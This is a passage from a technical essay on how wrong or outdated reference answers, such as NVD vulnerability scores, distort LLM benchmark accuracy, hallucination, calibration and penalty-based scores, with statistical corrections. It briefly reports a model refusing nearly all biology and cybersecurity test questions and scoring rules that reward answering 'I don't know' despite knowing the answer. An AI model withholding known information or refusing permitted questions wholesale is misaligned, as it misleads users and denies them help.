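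| August 2025 | November 2025 (9.8) | October 2025 (answers 7.8) | The reference is too recent for the question and the model is right |
| August 2025 | August 2025 (7.8) | October 2025 (answers 9.8) | Model error: it gave a later score for an earlier date |
| December 2025 | November 2025 (9.8) | November 2025 (answers 7.8) | Probably a model error, since the new score was already public |
| Any date | Any date | Any date (answers 8.6) | Model error: the NVD never listed this score |

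The evaluator first finds the last change on or before the date the question asks about. A reference copied before that change is out of date. If the model's information ends before the change, the model's age can explain an old answer. If both the reference and the model's information are more recent than the change, it cannot. An audit that checks only mismatches will miss the cases in the third row.

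An out-of-date model has still given its user a false answer, but it could have avoided this by adding a date, since "7.8 as of August 2025" would have been true. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that grades such dates. It generates questions from databases that store a start and an end date for every fact, such as which president of Brazil left office exactly four months before 1 May 2019. The grader checks both the name and the date in the model's reply. On average, models gave a right answer with a wrong date 21.7% of the time. A severity test could work the same way if it stored each score with the period in which the NVD listed it.

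The model's date is the hardest of the three to establish. Developers often publish a cutoff for their training data, but a model may have seen little from the last few months before it, so the sixth row in the table is only "probably" an error. A model with web search has information up to the day of the test, but only if it runs a search. Old text in the prompt, such as a description from 2024, can also lead a model to give an out-of-date answer, however recent its training. BoolQ comes with a passage for each question, and when Jiang and colleagues included the passages, GPT-4o-mini's Temporal Alignment Gap fell from 4.44 to −14.89 points. Six of the other seven models also moved towards the old answers.

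The test works best for questions about what a record contains. The world's most populous country changed, but the flaw in CVE-2025-3484 did not change between August and September. If the question is how severe the flaw is, and 9.8 is the correct score, then 7.8 was already wrong when the NVD published it.

### What a change history can settle

The NVD publishes a change history for each record, listing the date and source of each change and the old and new values. The three-date test depends on that date. For CVE-2025-3484, the history could show whether the NVD listed 7.8 while AthenaBench was collecting its data, and so whether the reference went out of date or was a label error from the start.

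Change histories can also help when a test has no snapshot date, as with CTIBench. They show when the NVD listed each reference score. An evaluator can narrow down when the team copied the data by finding where these periods overlap for many records. A score that the NVD didn't list during the shared period is likely to be a copying error.

An unchanged score on a revised record is weaker evidence than it was before April 2026, because it could then mean that an analyst had looked again and kept the score, but now it may mean that nobody has looked. The history also gives the date when the NVD changed its record, which can be weeks after the supplier published the facts. A model that reads the supplier's notice may be ahead of the official record, and a grader that relies on the record's dates would mark its answer wrong. The history often gives no reason for a new value, so the evaluator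 may not learn whether the analyst had new evidence or was correcting a mistake.

Evaluators also need to check that a gap or an old value is in the database itself and not just in their copy of it. Heaton (2026), in *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone*, analysed 400,837 vulnerabilities and at first blamed the public databases for a gap that was in his own data. He withdrew that claim in October 2026. He also found that 188 of 1,733 exploited flaws had scores below 7.0, but he used current scores and notes that ratings tend to rise after publication. More of the 1,733 may have started below 7.0, and he would need the history of each record to count them.

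## Can statistics recover the true error rate?

Change histories and expert audits explain mismatches one question at a time, which is slow when a test has thousands of questions. An evaluator who only wants the model's overall accuracy may be able to estimate it without knowing which reference answers are wrong. Epidemiologists similarly estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their methods depend on assumptions about the test's errors, but several of those assumptions don't hold for official severity scores.

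### Correcting a score for faulty marks

Assume for now that every question has one right answer. Let θ be the model's true accuracy, meaning the share of its answers that are right. The grader marks a right answer correct with probability s, which is below 1 if some reference answers are wrong. It marks a wrong answer correct with probability a, for instance because the model made the same mistake as the reference. The observed accuracy, r, is then:

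r = s × θ + a × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (r − a) / (s − a)

Suppose the grader marks 90% of right answers correct (s = 0.90) and 5% of wrong answers correct (a = 0.05), and the observed accuracy is 0.70. The true accuracy is (0.70 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 0.765. Out of 1,000 answers, about 765 are right, and the grader marks about 688 of those correct. It also marks about 12 of the 235 wrong answers correct, which gives the observed total of 700.

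The correction comes from medical screening. Rogan and Gladen (1978) set it out in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. In their notation, θ is the share of people with a disease, s is the chance that the test detects it, and a is the chance that the test flags someone without it. They showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of θ. A faulty reference also distorts the measured accuracy of anything researchers compare with it. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, pointed out that a computer's diagnoses look worse than they are when researchers take a physician's diagnosis as correct. Walter and Irwig warned against assuming that a senior clinician is always right.

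If s and a are equal, the marks carry no information about θ and the correction is impossible. If they are close, small errors in estimating them produce large errors in θ, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cautions. Having too few human checks can also produce large errors in θ. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a model checked whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the researchers had human labels for only three titles that were not in it. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

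Correcting the overall accuracy also doesn't remove the distortion in results for individual categories. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 medical cases, 10% of them with a disease. In one simulation, the reference labelled every real case correctly but also labelled 10% of the healthy people as ill. That makes 1,000 true positives and 900 false ones, so a perfect diagnostic model agrees with only 1,000 of the 1,900 positive labels and appears to miss 47% of cases. (The paper's abstract puts the false-positive rate at 5%, but at that rate the model would appear to miss only 31%.) The same could happen with a rare severity level such as Low. If a reference wrongly rated even a small share of other flaws as Low, a model that rated every flaw correctly would seem to miss many Low ones.

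### When only the share of faulty marks is known

An evaluator may know roughly how many marks are faulty without knowing which way they err. Let u be the share of all answers that are right but marked wrong, and v the share that are wrong but marked right. Then:

θ = r + u − v

If the evaluator knows only the total share of faulty marks, f = u + v, the true accuracy could be anywhere from r − f, if every faulty mark counts a wrong answer as right, to r + f, if every faulty mark counts a right answer as wrong. With an observed accuracy of 0.70 and 10% of marks faulty, the true accuracy is between 0.60 and 0.80. These bounds require no assumption about how the faults arise.

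The real effect is often smaller because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel. In the catalogue study, the checking model made 24 mistakes in about 200 verdicts, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other. About 12% of its verdicts were wrong, but the measured rate moved by only four points.

The share of wrong reference answers can stand in for f if the grader is reliable. A wrong reference answer produces a faulty mark only when the model matches it or gives the right answer, so faulty marks can't outnumber wrong reference answers. But the share has to describe the whole test, so an audit of only suspicious questions isn't enough.

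The bounds are most troubling for rankings. Suppose model A scores 72% and model B 68%, with 10% of reference answers faulty. A's true accuracy lies between 62% and 82%, and B's between 58% and 78%. The true ranking could be reversed even though both models were marked against the same reference. If A matched a wrong reference answer on 2% of the questions and B answered all of those correctly, fixing the reference would lower A's score by two points and raise B's by two, leaving both at 70%. Without further assumptions, A is certain to be more accurate only if its lead exceeds twice the share of faulty reference answers, which here means 20 points.

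A much smaller lead is enough if s and a are the same for both models. In that case:

r(A) − r(B) = (s − a) × (θ(A) − θ(B))

The observed order is then right, but the observed gap is too small. With s = 0.90 and a = 0.05, an observed lead of four points means a true lead of 4.7 points. But the assumption fails if one model has learned the reference's mistakes. For example, suppose two models are both right 75% of the time and both have s = 0.90. If a is 0.05 for the first, it scores 68.75%. If the second was trained on the same official source and repeats its mistakes, its a might be 0.30, and it would score 75%, more than six points higher with the same accuracy.

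### How many answers people still have to check

In practice, people have to estimate s and a by checking a sample of the marks. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give an approximate formula for the resulting uncertainty. With M automatic marks, and separate human checks of n₁ right answers and n₀ wrong ones, it is:

Variance of θ ≈ [r(1 − r)/M + θ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²a(1 − a)/n₀] / (s − a)²

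Suppose the earlier model's observed accuracy of 0.70 comes from 1,000 automatic marks, and experts check 100 further answers and find 76 right and 24 wrong. The formula gives a standard error of 3.7 points, so the estimate is 76.5% with a 95% margin of about 7.3 points either way. An unlimited supply of automatic marks would reduce the margin only to 6.5 points, because the uncertainty about s and a would remain. The experts' 100 verdicts alone would give a margin of 8.3 points, so the correction narrows the margin by one point.

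Calibrating a judge often saves no human labels. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test, and used the known answers in place of human labels. They worked out whether calibrating each judge would take fewer human labels than checking the tested model's answers directly. It did for only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and tested model, and for none on MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images. Even this comparison favors the judges, because it leaves out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to calibrate them on.

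A grader can be highly accurate and still not be useful for this purpose, because the correction depends on the gap between s and a. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers, yet calibrating it would take about four times as many human labels as a direct check. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a grader that accepted every answer would have been right 80.5% of the time, even though s and a would both equal 1 and there would be no gap.

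### Methods for imperfect graders

Several recent methods try to get more from a small set of human checks. One family, prediction-powered inference, avoids estimating s and a. The evaluator draws a random sample of the model's answers and has people check them. The estimate is:

θ = (share right in the sample, by human check) + λ × (automatic score on all answers − automatic score on the sample)

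The weight λ controls how much the automatic marks count. Suppose people mark 78% of the sample correct, while the grader marks 73% of the same sample and 70% of the full set correct. With λ = 1, the estimate is 78 + (70 − 73) = 75%. It is lower than 78% because the sample was slightly easier than the full set, judging by the automatic marks. However, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes, each new model needs its own human checks. The older correction can reuse one set of checks for many models, but only if the grader's error rates are the same for all of them.

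*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) keeps the older correction, adds a confidence interval, and shows how to split human checks between right and wrong answers to shorten the interval. In the example with 100 checks, the best split would be about 82 right answers and 18 wrong ones, because most of the uncertainty comes from s.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, January 2026) turns the correction into a pass-or-fail test. The evaluator sets a maximum failure rate, and the method limits the chance of passing a model that exceeds it. Suppose the maximum is 25%, and the grader flags 90% of real failures and 5% of good answers. A model exactly at the limit would have 0.90 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.75 = 26.25% of its answers flagged. The passing threshold has to be below that, to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the grader's error rates.

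The paper's main simulation uses 10,000 automatic marks and 100 human labels. With those sizes and 25 failures among the 100, a model passes only if the grader flags fewer than 22.2% of its answers, which corresponds to an estimated failure rate below about 20.3%. A standard test on the 100 human labels alone would require a rate below about 17.9%, so using the grader lets the evaluator pass somewhat weaker models at the same risk. If the evaluator knew the grader's error rates exactly, the threshold would rise to 25.5% of answers flagged, or a failure rate of 24.1%, so most of the caution comes from having only 100 human labels.

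The promised limit on wrongly passing a model, usually 5%, is approximate. The paper's abstract describes a guarantee for finite samples, but the theorem adds an error term that shrinks as the samples grow. Feng, Shen and colleagues accept that the approximation may not hold when failures are rare or the human-labelled set is tiny. They also stress that the guarantee is relative to the human labels, so any bias in them carries over into the result. In their experiments, prediction-powered inference was usually better than their own method at passing good models, but they prefer theirs because it shows how the grader errs.

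*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, April 2026) presents a method designed to lower the average error rather than provide a guarantee. The method finds the failure rate and the two grader error rates that together best explain all the data, but it keeps the grader's rates within a plausible range based on the human labels. For example, if the grader caught nine of ten known failures, the method limits its detection rate to between about 71% and 94%. This stops a handful of labels from pulling the estimate to an extreme value.

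The restriction adds some bias but reduces random variation. On tests with toxic comments and unsafe model replies, it reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that treated easy and hard cases separately reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. Shen and colleagues' theory covers only fixed values for the grader's rates, not the ranges they used in practice. It also shows that bias from a wrong fixed value doesn't shrink as data accumulates, so the restriction is more useful for small samples than for large ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that the main alternatives without restrictions are equally precise for large samples.

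| Method | Trusted sample | What the evaluator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Basic correction | Enough right and wrong answers to estimate s and a | An accuracy estimate, unstable when s and a are close |
| Prediction-powered inference | A random sample of each model's answers | An estimate that needs no assumptions about how the grader errs |
| January's pass-or-fail test | 100 human labels in the main simulation | An approximate limit on the chance of passing a bad model |
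| April's restricted estimate | A small random sample, with the largest gains when labels are few | A lower average error, with some bias and no guarantee for the version used |

All of these methods need a sample that the evaluator can trust. The people checking that sample should not see the automatic verdict. The labelling form in the catalogue study displayed it, which may have drawn people towards agreeing with it. Trusted labels are even harder to get for severity scores, because specialists often choose different vectors for the same flaw, as the NVD's inspectors found. An evaluator who hired one specialist to produce 100 trusted labels would be measuring agreement with that specialist.

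### Estimating error rates without a perfect reference

Medical statisticians can estimate error rates without a trusted sample by using a latent-class model, which treats the true answer as hidden and infers it from the pattern of agreement among several imperfect sources. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents one for patient records. The calculation starts with a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority view. It then estimates how often each source departs from that guess, revises the guess by giving more weight to the sources that seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

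Hui and Walter showed that two sources can be enough to recover the true error rate. Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in a US school district and a sanatorium.

| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |

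There are six unknowns: a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate for each test, and the share of infected people in each place. Each column has four counts, but the fourth follows from the other three and the total, so the two columns give six independent counts. These can determine the unknowns if the disease is more common in one place than the other and each test has the same error rates in both. The estimated infection rates are 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. Mantoux misses 3.4% of cases and falsely flags 0.7% of healthy people, while Tine misses 3.1% and falsely flags 1.6%.

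A second solution, in which the healthy and infected groups are swapped and both tests are nearly always wrong, fits the counts equally well. The statistician has to rule it out by assuming that the tests are better than chance.

Hui and Walter compared their results with a study of 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture. In that study, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% of cases and the Tine test missed 3.3%, which is close to their results. However, the check is not fully independent, because it comes from the same sanatorium research as the second column.

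An evaluator could apply the method to one metric at a time. For example, the hidden fact might be whether an attacker needs an account to exploit a flaw. The sources might be the NVD and a CNA, and the two groups might be flaws in web applications and flaws in operating systems. The tested model could serve as a third source, and the calculation would estimate its error rate along with those of the other two.

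### Copied answers and shared mistakes

The method assumes that sources make their mistakes independently. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. The assumption is less convincing in their own example, where both tests look for a skin reaction on the arm. The data can't show whether the assumption holds, because with six facts and six unknowns the model fits perfectly either way.

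Copying between sources can make these estimates badly wrong. If one source errs on 20% of yes-or-no questions and a second source copies it, the two never disagree, so the calculation gives both an error rate of zero. A third source that works independently and also errs 20% of the time will agree with the pair only when all three are right (64% of questions) or all three are wrong (4%). Because the calculation treats the pair's answers as correct, it gives the third source an error rate of 32% instead of 20%.

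Canonical's copy of the NVD's runC vector would have this effect. Copying may also be one reason CNAs that publish after the NVD agree with it more often. A model trained on NVD scores would reproduce some of the NVD's mistakes, which would similarly make both the model and the NVD look more accurate than they are.

Sources can make the same mistakes without copying each other. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that medical tests often measure the same substance, or all do worse on mild cases. A vague vulnerability description is like a mild case because every analyst who reads it lacks the same fact. The assumption that errors are independent sometimes holds. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* found no convincing sign of correlated errors among laboratory methods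 for identifying a gene variant. It also notes that correlated errors would make the methods look more accurate than they are.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly is close to copying. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 verdicts from seven open models, which judged whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. Each model judged each answer ten times. If ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer, N verdicts are worth this many independent ones:

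N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

For Qwen3-32B, ρ was 0.717 with the standard prompt, so ten verdicts gave as much information as 10 / 7.45, or 1.34, independent ones. On the part of the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten verdicts were equivalent to at most 1.81 independent ones for any model or prompt. Asking more often would hardly help, since the equivalent number of independent verdicts can't rise above 1/ρ.

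Zhang and Martinez then fitted a standard latent-class model to the verdicts and compared its results with human labels. The latent-class model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set. Its 95% intervals for how often a model accepted wrong answers contained the true rate in none of them.

Their improved version adds a parameter for the correlation. Its intervals contained the true figure in 19 of 21 cases on the balanced questions, but in only 12 of 21 on a harder set. Most of those failures came when a model accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, which breaks the better-than-chance assumption. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* concludes from simulations that allowing for correlation does not solve the problem if the correlation is modeled in the wrong form.

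A few trusted labels helped more. When the researchers revealed the true label for 10% of items, at most 15 in each set, the average error in the estimated share of right answers fell from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points in cases where models were better than chance. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose the labelled items to have nearly the same mix of right and wrong answers as the full set. The labels did not help identify which individual answers were right.

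### Two conventions and one hidden truth

Even if errors were independent, latent-class models would not suit every severity score, because they also assume that each question has one true answer, which every source is trying to report. The sources for the runC flaw gave three different values for Privileges Required. A latent-class model would treat one value as true and the others as mistakes, but the sources may differ because they disagree about whether root access inside a container counts as a privilege.

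The outcome then depends on which convention is more popular. Suppose two of three scoring bodies treat a visit to a web page as user interaction and the third, as a matter of policy, does not. The calculation would give the third body a high error rate on flaws of this kind. If a body that shared the third's policy replaced one of the first two, the other would get the high error rate instead, even though the flaws were the same.

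Zhang and Martinez also assume a single true state for each item. When they inspected the items on which models disagreed most, they found some whose published label was hard to settle, and they accept that part of the measured model error may come from the labels. An evaluator can make the assumption more reasonable by narrowing the question. For example, "Does the attacker need root access inside the container?" has one answer under a stated set-up. Statistics can help estimate who gets such questions wrong, but they can't determine which convention to use.

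### Errors on contested and uncontested items

A simpler diagnostic requires only a second set of labels. The evaluator separates the items on which the two labellers agree from those on which they differ, then counts the model's errors in each group. If most errors fall on the disputed items, the score may reflect disagreement about the labels more than the model's ability.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tried this in November on Laya, a small model that chooses from a list of options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. They tested it on 1,065 items, which an independent model also labelled. The figures are averages over four training runs.

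| | Items | Laya's errors | Error rate | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two labels differ | 37 | 15 | 39.9% | 11% |
| The two labels agree | 1,028 | 125 | 12.2% | 89% |

Laya was more than three times as likely to be marked wrong on a contested item as on an uncontested one, but contested items were rare and accounted for only 15 of its 140 errors. Accepting either label would raise its accuracy from 86.9% to 88.0%, which is about 12 more correct answers. So when Laya disagreed with the reference on a contested item, it usually gave the second labeller's answer.

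The other 125 errors look like genuine mistakes, and some separate evidence supports this. More than half of all the errors came from messages in several languages, where the two labellers agreed on 97.2% of items. Laya's underlying model learned mainly from English text, and a much simpler program that counts words and groups of letters did better on these messages.

But two labellers can agree and both be wrong. Every label in this study came from a language model. One model wrote the messages and their intended answers, then answered the messages without seeing those answers, and the researchers dropped any item where the two answers differed. That screening removed many items that might have been contested. As Khan and Misri point out, it could not remove a mistake that the model made both times, and a labeller from another model family may share the mistake. All eight models that misjudged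 Scope in the CVSS specification's Microsoft Word example would have put that example among the uncontested items, with the wrong label.

The result also doesn't carry over to severity scoring, where contested items are far more common. The NVD and CNAs gave different scores to about 61% of the records they both scored. On a test with that share of contested items, a model with Laya's two error rates would make 84% of its errors on those items.

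Checking a random sample from both groups guards against shared mistakes and gives an estimate of true accuracy as well. Let c be the share of items that are contested. Then:

θ = c × (accuracy on contested items) + (1 − c) × (accuracy on uncontested items)

Suppose 40% of items are contested, and experts check 50 contested and 50 uncontested items. They find the model right on 45 of the uncontested items. On the contested items, they find it right on 25 and wrong on 15, and can't settle the other 10. Counting those 10 as wrong gives an accuracy of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 74%, and counting them as right gives 82%. Checking more items would reduce the sampling error in both figures, but the gap between them would close only if someone found the facts needed to settle the unresolved items or chose a convention for scoring them.

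## What a flawed reference does to hallucination and honesty scores

Besides accuracy, developers and testing companies report how often a model hallucinates, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and how it scores when wrong answers lose points. All these figures depend on the same grading of answers, so a wrong reference answer can make a model that answered correctly look careless or overconfident. The size of the effect varies widely between figures.

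### What AA-Omniscience counts as a hallucination

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, runs a prominent test of hallucination. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model marks each answer correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). The published figures are:

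- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate counts only the questions a model didn't get right. It is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* currently ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. It therefore got about 12% of the questions wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 57%. HalluLens divides wrong answers by attempted questions instead, which would give a rate of about 13% for the same answers. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%. A model can get a low rate by declining most questions.

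Errors in the reference distort this measure most for the models that know the most. The table compares two hypothetical models that answer only when they know the answer. Errors in the reference cause 2% of each model's correct answers to be marked wrong.

| | Model that knows 40% | Model that knows 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 60% | 5% |
| Right answers marked wrong, as a share of all questions | 0.8% | 1.9% |
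| Hallucination rate | 1.3% | 27.5% |
| Wrong marks as a share of attempts | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Net score | 38.4 instead of 40 | 91.2 instead of 95 |

The better model appears to hallucinate about 20 times as often because the rate is a share of a model's failures, and this model has few other failures. A model that answered every question correctly would have a hallucination rate of 100% if a single reference were wrong. This mattered less in 2025, when the best net score was 4.8 and a model that declined every question would have come fourth out of 36.

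The hallucination rate also feeds into Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models that gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (one minus the hallucination rate) 5%. If wrong references had caused Claude Fable 5.2's correct answers to be marked wrong on 3% of the questions, its real accuracy would be 82% and its real hallucination rate 50%. Correcting those grades would add about 0.7 points to its Index score. When version 5 of the Index came out in October, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a one-point gap between the top two models. Faults that affected both models' scores equally would not change their order.

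### Contested and outdated questions in AA-Omniscience

Jackson and colleagues tried to exclude contested questions. A system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each needed a single correct answer. The system revised or dropped ambiguous questions. For example, one question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, and the system narrowed it by specifying a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

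Narrowing a question, like AmbigQA's rewording, doesn't help when two authorities answer the same clear question differently. A system that writes a question from one source may also miss the other source. Naming the source in the question would help, but the test's rules discourage questions that depend on a particular source, with exceptions for fields such as law. A question about the score CISA gave a security flaw might break that rule.

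The test handles changing facts better. Its questions include details such as software version numbers, so a later release doesn't change the right answer. Fewer than 2% of the original questions concern facts first published in 2025. These questions put models with older training data at a disadvantage, which the researchers accept because they want to reward recent knowledge. A model that confidently repeats an old answer therefore counts as hallucinating, although under HalluLens's definition this would be a factual error, not a hallucination.

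Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that were too easy or already public, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong. Net scores fell by 2 points on average. As with SimpleQA Verified, the removal of easy questions makes it hard to tell how much the repairs affected scores.

Grading also adds errors. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a newer grading model for this and two other tests. Scores on the Index rose slightly, which the company attributes to more robust grading. The grading instructions in the 2025 paper are also inconsistent. An answer of "100.2 million" counts as correct when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" counts as only partially correct when the reference is 28.

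The Gemini results are somewhat reassuring about the references. A hallucination rate of 4% means that the grader marked each of the two models wrong on fewer than 5% of all the questions, so faulty references can't have made it reject right answers on more than that. There may be other faulty references among the questions the models declined.

### Stated confidence and calibration error

A model is calibrated if it is right as often as its stated confidence implies. To measure this, evaluators group answers by confidence and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For N answers, with n of them in group g:

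Calibration error = Σ (n / N) × |average confidence in g − share of g marked correct|

HLE-Diamond, a cleaned set of 1,000 hard questions from the test Humanity's Last Exam, prompts models for a confidence score with every answer, which this formula requires.

A model that states 95% confidence in each of 1,000 answers and gets 950 right should have a calibration error of zero. If the reference rejects 10% of the right answers and accepts no wrong ones, the evaluator will mark only 855 correct and report an error of 9.5 percentage points, the same result as for an overconfident model that was right 85.5% of the time. When a well-calibrated model states a confidence of q and the reference rejects a fraction d of right answers, the model appears overconfident by q × d, so this error is largest for the answers that deserve the most confidence.

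A 10% rejection rate is high but plausible. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used tests, from 2% for MMLU Math to 42% for GSM8K. Some of these questions may have faults other than a wrong reference answer. The calibration formula doesn't account for contested or outdated items, so the evaluator has to deal with them before applying it.

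### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary scoring encourages models to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess can raise a score but never lower it. Of ten popular tests that the researchers examined, only one gave any credit for admitting ignorance. They published a later version of their argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in May 2026.

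They propose stating a confidence target, t, in the prompt. The model should answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the grader marks a model's answers correct with probability m, the expected score per answer is:

m − (1 − m) × t/(1 − t) = (m − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when m is greater than t, so a model that estimates its own accuracy correctly scores best by following the instruction. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5 and 9 at t = 0.9. The paper gives 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. AA-Omniscience's net score uses a penalty of 1, but its prompt doesn't state a threshold. Kalai and colleagues think the threshold should be explicit, because otherwise developers will disagree about how cautious a model should be.

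At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. With a perfect reference, a model that is right 95% of the time has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points per answer. If the reference rejects 10% of the model's right answers and accepts no wrong ones, the grader marks 85.5% correct, and the expected score falls to 0.855 − 0.145 × 9 = −0.45. The model would then score higher by declining every question, even though it is calibrated and accurate enough to answer.

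| Target t | Penalty | Expected score, perfect reference | Expected score, faulty reference | True accuracy needed to gain by answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.71 | Above 55.6% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.42 | Above 83.3% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.50 | −0.45 | None is high enough |

In the last row, a model that is always right still only breaks even. Each right answer that the reference rejects loses the model 1/(1 − t) points, which is 2 points at t = 0.5 but 10 at t = 0.9. Strict targets, which are meant for situations where errors are dangerous, therefore need the references with the fewest errors. For the 95% model to break even at t = 0.9, the reference can reject no more than about 5.3% of the model's right answers.

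Contested items cause a different problem, because the scoring can reward a model for withholding information it has learned. In the paper's formal argument, a model's uncertainty concerns which answers the grader will accept. A model may have learned that CVE-2021-42141, the tinyDTLS flaw, has official scores of 9.8 and 7.5, but not which one the evaluator chose. If it gives each score a 50% chance of being accepted, its best reply at t = 0.9 is "I don't know".

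Kalai and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. Their definition of an error doesn't cover questions whose meaning depends on context outside the prompt, and they call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" incomplete. They also note that a model can express uncertainty by hedging or asking questions, but the proposed scoring has no separate mark for either.

### One number, both numbers or a refusal

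Graders treat replies to a contested question very differently. Suppose the question is "What is the CVSS v3.1 base score of CVE-2021-42141?" and the reference answer is 9.8. A model could reply "7.5", say that the NVD's page lists both 9.8 and CISA's 7.5, or decline to answer.

AA-Omniscience's published instructions don't settle how to mark the reply with both numbers. They count an answer as partially correct if it has more detail than the reference, which seems the closest fit. But the paper also describes a correct answer as one that fully contains the reference, and this reply does. In the nearest worked example, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but names two people who might have, one of whom did. The grader should mark that answer "not attempted" because the model said it didn't know, but the reply with both numbers includes no such statement.

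*CalibraRL* (2026) describes a way to train models that answer from supplied documents. It checks each answer against a set of acceptable references. If both official scores are in the set, either should count as correct.

| Grading scheme | "7.5" | Both scores, with sources | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Incorrect | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| AA-Omniscience | Incorrect, −1 | Unclear, probably partially correct, 0 | Not attempted, 0 |
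| Kalai and colleagues, t = 0.9 | Incorrect, −9 | No rule: +1, 0 or −9 | 0 |
| *CalibraRL*, with both scores in the set | Correct | Probably correct | Abstention |

An honesty score should favour the reply with both numbers, provided that it attributes them correctly, because it tells the user what the official record contains and that the sources disagree. The reply "7.5" gives a real official score but omits its source, so the user can't tell that another body rates the flaw Critical. The reply "I don't know" is false if the model has learned both scores, yet every scheme in the table scores it as neutral or better.

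This preference shouldn't extend to every reply that gives two numbers. If the user asks for CISA's score, the best answer is 7.5. If official sources agree, a model that offers a second number is guessing, and the evaluator should not give it full credit. The penalty could apply to claims about the record, which the evaluator can check against a dated copy. A model that says MITRE scored the flaw at 8.6 would then lose 9 points at t = 0.9, regardless of which official score is better.

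Models also refuse for reasons other than uncertainty. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. Those refusals came from Anthropic's safety rules, so they are weak evidence of what the model knew. Vals AI published one set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure and another that included answers from Claude Opus 4.8, the model that takes over when Fable 5 refuses. An honesty score that rewards abstention would need to separate policy refusals from admissions of ignorance.

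### When the marks become training rewards

Developers can use the same marks to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two existing methods that penalize wrong answers. TruthRL takes off one point for an error, and Reinforced Hesitation trains separate models with different penalties. The paper treats every incorrect answer as a hallucination, so training with a faulty reference would teach a model to avoid a true answer.

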